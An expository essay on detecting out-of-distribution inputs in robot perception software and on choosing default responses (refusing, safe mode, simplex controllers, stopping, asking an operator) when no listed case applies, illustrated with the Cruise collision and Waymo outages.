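A company can use its log to estimate how often its robots will meet something new, but not to tell whether the scene in front of one robot right now is new. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is an attempt to recognize new scenes as they occur. A program scores how closely each input resembles the software's training data and raises an alarm if the score is too low, so nobody has to name the new thing beforehand.

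### What counts as out of distribution

Training data come from a *distribution*, which is a set of possible inputs together with how often each one occurs. An OOD input comes from a different distribution, though Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of what makes data OOD. Several kinds of change can produce such inputs:

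| Change | What happens | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Familiar things look different but keep their correct labels | Snow covers the bicycles |
| Semantic shift | Things appear that the software has no label for | A household robot arrives |
| Label shift | Familiar things become more or less common | The robot moves to a city with more pedestrians |
| Concept shift | The same input now calls for a different answer | Worn motors respond less to the same command |

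Covariate and semantic shift call for different responses. The software should recognize a snow-covered bicycle as a bicycle, so an alarm would mostly be a nuisance. The software has no correct label for a household robot, so an alarm is the best it can do. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that engineers design networks to give the same answer despite changes in appearance, which makes those changes harder to detect from the network's answers.

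In *open-set recognition*, a program sorts inputs from known classes into those classes and rejects everything else, which is close to what OOD detection means for a classifier. *Anomaly detection* looks for inputs that differ markedly from the rest, whatever distribution they come from. If one training picture in a million shows a unicyclist, the next unicyclist is an anomaly but isn't OOD. A model may still make mistakes about her, because it can do badly on rare inputs even when the distribution hasn't shifted.

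### Why a new object gets an old label

Suppose the delivery robot's camera software has three labels: person, bicycle and crate. For each image x, a neural network computes one number per label, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits f₁, f₂ and f₃ into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The three probabilities always add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "none of these". If a household robot produces logits of 1 for person, 2 for bicycle and 7 for crate, the software reports a crate with a probability of 99%. That figure means "crate" fits much better than the other two labels, and it would be just as high if none of them fitted.

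Training doesn't correct this, because a network learns only the differences it needs to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently misclassify an airplane that shares some feature that separates cats from dogs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network they had trained on handwritten digits. On average, the network gave the digit it chose a probability of 91%.

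### Scoring how familiar an input looks

Researchers mostly compare detectors by two measures. *AUROC* is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. *FPR95* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

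The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, which is the probability of the winning label:

s(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

A confidence of 91% for random noise is absurd, but Hendrycks and Gimpel found that familiar images usually score even higher. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave pictures of unfamiliar scenes an average confidence of 72%, and the score separated them from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95%. Telling handwritten digits from typeface characters was harder, with an AUROC of 85%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Li and colleagues still considered their score highly competitive in 2025.

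Softmax discards some useful information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 5 and 4 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 8, 1 and 0, with 99.9% for the winner in both cases. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

T is a constant, usually 1. With T = 1, the two sets of logits have energies of about −12 and −8. Lower energy indicates a more familiar input, because training lowers the energy of the training examples. In one real pair of images, the softmax scores were 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the unfamiliar one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of softmax scores cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. When Liu and colleagues also trained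 the network on a large collection of other images as examples of outliers, the miss rate fell to about 3%.

Other detectors use the network's *features*, the list of numbers h(x) that it computes just before the logits. From the training data, engineers calculate the average features μ꜀ of each class c and a matrix V that describes how much the features normally vary. The *Mahalanobis distance* then measures how far an input is from the nearest class:

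d(x) = min꜀ (h(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h(x) − μ꜀)

The matrix matters because the same deviation is more surprising in a feature that varies little. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 4 adds 16 to the distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 when the standard deviation is 4.

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the training images and can calculate p(x), the likelihood of a given image. This seems to offer a more direct way to detect unfamiliar images, which should have a low likelihood, but several teams found that it often fails. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes experiments published in 2019 showing that deep generative models can assign *higher* likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the kind of images they learned from.

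For example, suppose each training image consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of an image's likelihood is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared numbers. Half that sum is about 500 for a typical image and 0 for a blank image of all zeros. The blank image therefore has the highest likelihood of any image, although the process that made the training set would practically never produce it.

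Li and colleagues explain that a detector needs to compare two likelihoods. The odds that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of familiar images supplies only the denominator. Improving how well a generative model fits those images can even make detection worse. When Li and colleagues gradually substituted a crude default for a statistical model's estimates of how image features vary, the model fitted the familiar images less and less well, but detection steadily improved.

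### Near and far shifts

Detectors do much better with inputs that look nothing like the training data, which researchers call *far* shifts, than with *near* shifts, where the new things resemble familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector built on CLIP, a vision-language model that can measure how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares each image with the names of the known classes and with "negative" texts that describe other things. It tells photographs from handwritten digits almost perfectly, but it misses most of the unfamiliar images in two of the three near tests:

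| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Shift | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | Near | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Textures | Far | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (hard examples) | Near | 84.2% | 60.9% |

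*DUO* (2026) combines two signals from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It averages an AUROC of 83.5% on near shifts between sets of small photographs, compared with 79.4% for the best rival tested. Near shifts probably matter more for the delivery robot, since it is more likely to confuse a household robot with a crate than with a handwritten digit. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) makes the same point about safety-critical systems in general and notes that many older studies tested mostly on far shifts.

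The size of the gap between near and far shifts depends partly on how researchers define the two. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the standard benchmark suite sorts the CIFAR test sets by similarity in appearance and content, but it sorts the ImageNet test sets by how hard they are to detect. Results on near shifts from ImageNet are therefore poor partly because those test sets were labeled near for being hard to detect. The gap is also large on CIFAR, where the labels don't depend on difficulty.

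Detectors that work on photographs may not work on other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Every detector that worked without labeled OOD examples had a median AUROC within one percentage point of guessing, and the best one averaged 53.1%. Even probes trained on labeled examples averaged only about 54%. A company therefore can't assume that a detector with good scores on photographs will work on its robots' motor currents or laser scans.

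### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They extended the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In this theory, each possible world has one distribution of familiar inputs and one of unfamiliar inputs. Detection is *learnable* for a set of worlds if a single algorithm approaches the performance of the best available classifier in every world in the set as it receives more familiar examples.

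If the set includes every possible world, detection isn't learnable for any classifier worth considering. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose plain boxes make up 10% of the delivery robot's familiar inputs and 40% of its unfamiliar ones, because some household robots look exactly like boxes. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, accepting everything that looks like a box causes errors on 0.4α of inputs, while rejecting it causes errors on 0.1(1 − α). Rejecting is better only if α is above 20%. An algorithm can't learn α from the training data, because the data contain no unfamiliar inputs.

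Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem, because any finite set of examples has gaps. If the training pictures show puddles one and three centimeters deep, a two-centimeter puddle might be a familiar input that happened not to come up, or it might be something new. The examples are the same in both cases, so any answer is wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable when the classifiers have limited flexibility, although that limit is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.

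Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger version with no restriction on the classifiers, disproving one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. But they also found conditions that make detection possible. They distinguish between learning eventually and learning from a number of examples that one can state in advance:

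| What is known about the inputs | Learnable eventually? | From a number of examples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and either distribution is smooth enough | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar inputs have a continuous density on a convex region | Yes | No |

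The method for the second row accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because no unfamiliar input is that close to a familiar one. It causes many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as new examples fill in the familiar region.

Fang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by a different argument. If familiar inputs can come from only finitely many possible distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each distribution has a single classifier that does nearly as well as possible both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them. They infer that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training set in content and style.

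Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and new inputs. This seems plausible when the new inputs are very different from the familiar ones. But the theorem helps an engineer only if she knows that new inputs will differ enough, and some won't, such as a fire hose that looks like a crack in the paving.

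### Do the standard methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that using ordinary classifiers for OOD detection is fundamentally flawed, with no easy fix. The goal is to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution, but softmax and energy scores measure whether the network is unsure which label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the input's features are far from those seen in training. They support their argument with several experiments.

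A network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had never required it to separate dogs from cats, so the features it computed for the two almost completely overlapped. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as out-of-distribution gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

A network's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label to choose, and detectors have trouble telling these pictures from unfamiliar ones (an AUROC of about 60%). The network was also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which it had never seen, as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, detectors using logit-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual threshold.

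To find out how much a better formula could help, Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images it will encounter. Even this "oracle" made errors on hard test sets, and the errors shrank only slowly with larger networks. The largest network, trained on internet-scale data, still left an error rate above 5% that no detector using its features could remove. A real detector does worse than the oracle, partly because the most useful features aren't known in advance. Choosing the best features for a given test set raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but features that worked for one kind of unfamiliar image worked poorly for others.

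A network can be given an extra label for "anything else" and trained on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained one to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A learned catch-all case has the same weakness as a catch-all column in the robot's table, because someone has to imagine what will fall into it. Training with sample outliers also made a network more than ten percentage points less accurate on unusual-looking pictures of familiar objects, such as blurred or noisy ones.

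*Bayesian* methods estimate uncertainty about the network itself, for example by comparing the answers of several networks. But this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar.

Some poor results come simply from benchmark errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that the "unfamiliar" images in one widely used benchmark included a class the network had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still agrees with Li and colleagues on the larger point, and finds a similar gap between real detectors and ones that have seen the unfamiliar data.

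Li and colleagues seem right that an ordinary classifier gives no assurance about new kinds of things. But its confidence, though it measures something else, can still be useful evidence. Low confidence does not prove that an image is unfamiliar, but it is more common with unfamiliar images. Whether this evidence is good enough depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how much harm a false alarm does.

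### Most alarms are false when novelty is rare

Suppose a detector catches 90% of novel inputs and raises false alarms for 5% of ordinary ones, which would be an excellent result on a near shift. One input in 10,000 is novel. Among a million inputs, there will be:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 90 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,085 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are real, or about 0.18%. If the delivery robot checked one image per second, it would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds. A hundred robots working ten-hour days would raise 180,000 false alarms a day, and at three minutes per alarm, the company would need 900 operators to check them. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise false alarms on only about one in 11,000 ordinary inputs.

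The AUROC scores reported in benchmarks don't reflect this problem because they don't depend on how common novel inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC isn't ideal when the numbers of familiar and novel inputs differ greatly, and also reported a measure based on the share of alarms that are real. When they tested a news classifier on articles about two subjects left out of its training, the AUROC was 92%, but the other measure was only 56%. Those articles made up 4.5% of the test, 450 times the share of novel inputs in the robot's case.

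Waiting for several alarms in a row probably removes fewer false alarms than it would if errors on successive images were independent. With independent errors, three alarms in a row would happen for 0.0125% of ordinary inputs and 73% of novel ones, so about 37% of these triple alarms would be real. But successive images from a robot are very similar, as Sinha and colleagues stress, so a strange reflection that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well.

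Adapting a detector during deployment can make it less accurate. Some detectors collect the strangest inputs they encounter and treat anything similar as unfamiliar. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that this can reduce accuracy when novel inputs are rare and arrive in bursts. During a long stretch with nothing new, the detector collects ordinary inputs that look a little unusual, then starts flagging others like them. Detectors without a safeguard ended up to 16 percentage points of AUROC below versions that hadn't adapted. A stricter test for adding inputs to the collection prevents this collapse. However, the paper also proves that harmless change and real novelty can produce identical streams of unlabeled data, so the test can't always tell them apart.

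False alarms do much less harm if the detector only chooses which footage to save. In the example above, a flagged image is 18 times as likely as a random one to show something novel, so engineers who review flagged footage will find new types of event much faster. Sinha and colleagues recommend choosing data this way because a fleet records far more than it can store or label.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unaddressed situations

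Even a detector that made no errors would answer a different question from the one a specification raises. It separates inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't, while an engineer wants to know where the robot's table gives a bad response. The two divisions cut across each other:

| | The table gives a good response | The table gives a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | An adult walks past | The recipient enters the code halfway across a street |
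| Looks unfamiliar | A child in a dinosaur costume blocks the way | Someone lifts the robot |

The detector is likely to flag the dinosaur, although "obstacle ahead" in the specification already covers it. It is unlikely to flag the recipient, because the training data contain many people and streets. It may also miss the police cordon. If the robot's camera has often recorded quiet streets and strips of plastic tape, the image may not be unusual.

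Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot. In their example of a delivery drone, failing to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away will probably do no harm, but failing to detect a nearby tree in the drone's path could cause a crash. A useful monitor would estimate how an error in the vision software affects the drone's plans, and could draw on sensors that this software doesn't use.

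Engineers usually train vision software on shuffled images from many trips and all kinds of weather, but a robot encounters only one kind of weather on any one trip. A few scattered errors may be harmless, but fog can cause the same error in every image for an hour. A robot's own behavior can also lead it into unfamiliar conditions. If a drone learned how others react to it while flying slowly, its predictions may fail when it flies fast. It can avoid this problem by slowing down, without having to detect that conditions are unfamiliar.

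This approach narrows the gap between detection and specification, but someone has to define poor performance. For example, a monitor that predicts only collisions would not stop the robot from driving under the police tape.

### Asking a model that has seen more of the world

Vision-language models have learned from far more images and text than a robot's own software, so they can often name things that the software has no label for. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses GPT-4, a language model, to generate labels from the known classes. LLaVA, a vision-language model, then proposes candidates for unfamiliar things, and the method selects the one least like the known class. This automatically extends the detector's vocabulary to some objects that its engineers didn't think of, though the detector still relies on a list.

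A company could also skip the list and have a model answer a question about each scene, such as whether anything in it should stop a delivery robot. That question concerns the scene's meaning rather than its statistics, so the model could flag the police cordon even if every part of the image was familiar, as long as it detected the tape.

In a recent test, the best models interpreted images accurately but not consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning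 time helped much less with visual perception than with text. The questions were developed from ones that at least one model had failed, so error rates on ordinary scenes are probably lower.

Other tests suggest that reliability varies greatly with the task. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions in each of three runs, and the same 62% of the counting questions. Asking another of these models would not have helped with those questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than people on questions about where objects are in real scenes. It correctly answered 94% of questions about relative position, against 87% for people, and 86% of questions about which objects are near each other, against 71%. The comparison is only indicative, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated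 scenes, people did better than the untuned models.

High accuracy wouldn't remove the base-rate problem either. If a model caught 98% of novel scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary ones, about one alarm in 205 would be real. A company could improve on this by using the model only to check alarms from the detector in the earlier example. Of that detector's 50,085 alarms, the model would pass on about 88 real ones and 1,000 false ones, raising the share of real alarms from 0.18% to 8%. This assumes that the two make unrelated errors, but an odd reflection might cause both to make a mistake. The model would also check only the scenes the first detector flagged, which probably wouldn't include a police cordon on an ordinary-looking street.

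## What to do when no listed case applies

Suppose that a detector on the delivery robot flags a fire hose as unfamiliar. The robot still has to do something, and its table has no cell for unfamiliar things. Its makers can give it a *default response*, which the robot carries out whenever no listed case applies. The main options are:

| Default | Safe if | At the fire hose |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the event | Unlisted events don't matter to the task | The robot drives onto the hose |
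| Carry on | Interrupting the task is more dangerous than finishing it | The robot drives onto the hose |
| Refuse | Nobody suffers if the requested action doesn't happen | The robot accepts no new trips but continues this one |
| Stop | The robot can stop in time, in a place where it can safely stay | The robot stands in front of the hose, perhaps in the firefighters' way |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller can keep the robot safe from its current position | The robot backs away slowly along the route it came by |
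| Ask a person | A competent person answers before waiting becomes dangerous | The robot sends a picture, and an operator picks another street |

Ignoring the event and carrying on lead to the same movement here, but for different reasons. A receiver can ignore a garbled message because the sender will repeat it. A robot halfway over tram tracks should carry on even if the event matters, because the tracks are a bad place to stop. Carrying on can also go badly wrong. In May 2026, a Waymo passenger posted that the car had "blasted through cones" in a freeway construction zone, according to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The post doesn't show what the software had detected.

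Asking a person is never a complete default, because the robot needs something to do while it waits. At the hose, the robot's best choice is probably to stop a few meters short, back out of the way and then call the operator. But it will do none of this if its software labels the hose "path clear", because then a listed case does apply.

### Refusing access and entering safe mode

Computer security has used refusal as its default for decades. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of *fail-safe defaults* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under which a system denies access unless a rule permits it. They reasoned that the designers of a large system will give some files too little thought, and that it is safer if nobody can open those. Mistakes are also easier to find this way, because someone wrongly locked out will complain, while someone wrongly let in may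 never mention it. A restrictive operational design domain (ODD) applies the same principle to driving conditions.

Refusal can do harm, and Saltzer and Schroeder count an intruder locking out authorized users as a security violation. But when people only want information, a refusal usually does no more than delay them.

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, argues that denying access is a safe default for files because someone who can't open a file still has all the information they had before. But when software controls a physical object, a refusal can leave the object doing whatever it was doing. Massacci describes an attack that cut off a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, from the internet. The controllers rebooted, found they still had no connection, and rebooted again. The heating eventually shut down, and residents had a freezing week before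 someone reconnected the system by hand behind a firewall.

His other example is the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots tried to pull the nose up, and nine seconds later the anti-stall software, acting on faulty sensor readings, pushed it down. Neither system checked permissions the way a file system does, so the parallel is loose. Still, people may need more control over a machine when its software is wrong, and a default of refusal gives them less.

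Spacecraft have a default called *safe mode*. *Rebooting Resembles February Event* (2009), a status report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes it as what the craft does when it has no more specific response to a condition. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines it as a state in which the craft switches off nonessential equipment and keeps itself pointed so that it has enough power, a stable temperature and a way to receive commands. In June 2009, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode for the sixth time since November 2006, after its computer unexpectedly rebooted.

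That makes it a catch-all case that works without a diagnosis. During a similar reboot that February, the craft protected itself long before engineers concluded that a cosmic ray or solar particle had probably caused the reboot.

JPL's design guide *Fault Protection* (1995) requires a spacecraft to keep itself safe for about two weeks without help. It also requires that a false alarm not endanger the spacecraft, which would be a sensible rule for any machine with an imperfect detector.

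During critical events such as entering orbit, the guide reverses its priorities and puts completing the maneuver before protecting the hardware. A craft that shut down its engine halfway through could fly past the planet. NASA has a similar rule for any essential activity that ground staff can't help with. Safe mode also disrupts missions that use electric engines, which may have to thrust for weeks or months at a time. Pujari and colleagues used records of 240 safe mode entries by 21 interplanetary craft to estimate how much of its time such a mission might lose to safe mode.

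Both defaults suit settings where doing nothing does little harm. A locked file stays on its disk, and a spacecraft coasting between planets has nothing to hit. The delivery robot can also wait safely at its station, but not in the middle of a street.

### Switching to a controller that engineers trust

An aircraft can't stop in midair, so it needs a default that keeps it flying. The *simplex architecture* provides one. It has a complex controller for normal use, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a *decision module* that chooses between them.

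Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. A small verified routine allows the fast program to rearrange the items but not change them, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program does the sorting. The output is always correct whatever errors the fast program contains, and nobody has to list those errors because the routine checks the result.

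A steering command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. The decision module instead checks whether the simple controller could still take over afterward. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from that state onward. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

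Suppose that the delivery robot's simple controller only brakes, at 1 meter per second squared. If the robot is moving at speed v and the nearest obstacle is at distance d, the state is recoverable when

v² / (2 × 1) ≤ d

At 1.4 meters per second, the robot needs 0.98 meters to stop. If the decision module runs ten times a second, the robot can travel another 14 centimeters between checks, so the module should switch when the obstacle is 1.12 meters away.

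The calculation is reliable only if d is accurate. If the software doesn't register the hose as an obstacle, d is the distance to something farther up the street, and the robot drives onto the hose without the simple controller taking over. A robot heading for a police cordon would also pass the check, since it could still brake in time for anything solid.

The architecture therefore depends on accurate measurements and on a correct description of the recoverable states. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), how engineers characterize those states limits how well they can design the switching logic. The decision module that runs this logic must also keep working. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the guarantee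 no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes the decision module. The architecture also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits until the simple controller has stabilized the system.

*Perception Simplex* (2022), by Bansal, Kim and colleagues, including Sha, extended the approach to faults in obstacle detection. The delivery robot could have a second detector that measures only how far things rise above the pavement. This detector would not need a category for hoses, but it would still miss the cordon.

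### Stopping, and the Cruise collision

An automated car that can't continue normally is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means a stop. Despite the name, the risk there need not be minimal, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. His subject is the collision of October 2, 2023, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and Koopman combined their findings into a timeline. These are the main events:

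| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software predicts paths on which a Nissan in the next lane could hit a woman in the crosswalk, but doesn't consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; immediate braking would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
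| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the car slow to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car stopped twice, each time because of a general rule that didn't require the software to detect a person under the car. It braked before the impact because something was in the road ahead, although the software was no longer reliably tracking a person there. While the car was pulling over, the trapped woman's body held it back and a front wheel spun. The software treated this as a loss of normal control and slowed the car, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

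The car dragged the woman because it followed the rule for a listed case. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to leave the traffic lane. To do so, it relied on the same perception software that had just lost track of her. The default of stopping had worked, but the first stop lasted only a twentieth of a second because the car was designed to move out of the lane immediately.

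The car misclassified the collision when it could have stayed put. Exponent blamed errors about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The events leading up to the impact look more like cases nobody had named. The software didn't consider that two other road users might collide, and it had no way to reason about a person who disappears from tracking a few feet away. Cruise staff said "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether it could have tracked the pedestrian. An event the software had no category for therefore seems to have led to one it misclassified. The published evidence can't completely settle this because Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably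 as possible.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is. This seems right, since Cruise's remote staff connected within seconds and could see and hear what had happened, and checking under the car is worth blocking a lane. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly.

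The remote staff were not a complete safeguard either. They described the crash as a minor collision, and there is no sign that they called emergency services, which learned of it from a bystander.

Staying put can also be dangerous. In July 2026, Barmann reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that vandals had left a Waymo passenger helpless and in grave danger. If a car stays still whenever people stand around it, attackers can hold it in place. A default for passenger cars may therefore need to distinguish a person who might be under the wheels from one who is trying to break in.

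### Asking a person, and the San Francisco outage

In the power outage of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars already had a suitable rule for dark traffic signals. The backlog came from some cars first asking remote staff for confirmation as an added precaution. Waymo says it introduced these requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages, but this one cut power to nearly a third of the city. Axios reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, and that remote staff advise the cars on the safest action but don't drive them.

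Waiting times can grow much faster than the number of requests. In the earlier example, requests from 100 delivery robots keep one operator busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and the time per request follows an exponential distribution with an average of three minutes, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait:

wait = 3 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. When ρ is 0.5, the average wait is three minutes. If the robots make 80% more requests, ρ rises to 0.9 and the wait to 27 minutes. If they make twice as many, the queue keeps growing. A company could therefore use this default for months without trouble and get little warning before it fails.

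The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also says the jams may have happened because the cars lost their wireless connections or because their software rejected everything the remote staff could suggest. Waymo later confirmed a backlog, but its account doesn't rule out either of these other explanations.

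Smith is mainly concerned with what a car does while it waits. He argues that a car qualifies as level 4, which needs nobody to take over, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. A car that simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably only level 3. He has therefore long urged SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

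The delivery robot's table has the same weakness, because after requesting the operator the robot waits indefinitely wherever it is. A deadline would help; if nobody answered within two minutes, the robot could return to the last place where it left room for a wheelchair to pass. This fallback should work without a connection, since the robot's makers can't know in advance why the operator is silent.

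Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests in the next outage, but it does less to reduce a surge of requests with a different cause. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on July 4, 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for rules on automated vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency responders.

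In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco traffic when heavy rain flooded parts of the city, in places up to three feet deep, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Stopping may well have been right for a car facing deep water, even though it was bad for the traffic behind.

None of these conditions was unusual. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. A drill could test what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once and some of their connections are cut, which can't be tested with one car at one dark signal.

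### Slowing down when the situation makes no sense

By August 2026, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that they kept encountering situations they had "no script to handle". Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that this will happen to every autonomous system. Their reasons include new inventions, unfamiliar places and the number of possible combinations. They add that developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, and that attackers look for whatever the developers didn't prepare for. Attackers also make statistical estimates of what remains unseen less reliable, because an event that is rare by chance can become common when someone causes it deliberately.

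Marron and colleagues think that systems can respond well to events that their specifications don't list, as people often do. They begin with a picture of drivers in Japan in 2011 turning around to flee a tsunami. Some of the drivers probably hadn't seen the wave and were copying the others. An automated car could also copy other drivers. For example, if its lane is empty and the next one has a long queue, its lane is probably blocked ahead, and it should join the queue.

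Another proposal is to write rules in abstract terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions would specify which sensor readings count as "not understood" and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle on a factory floor might stop at once.

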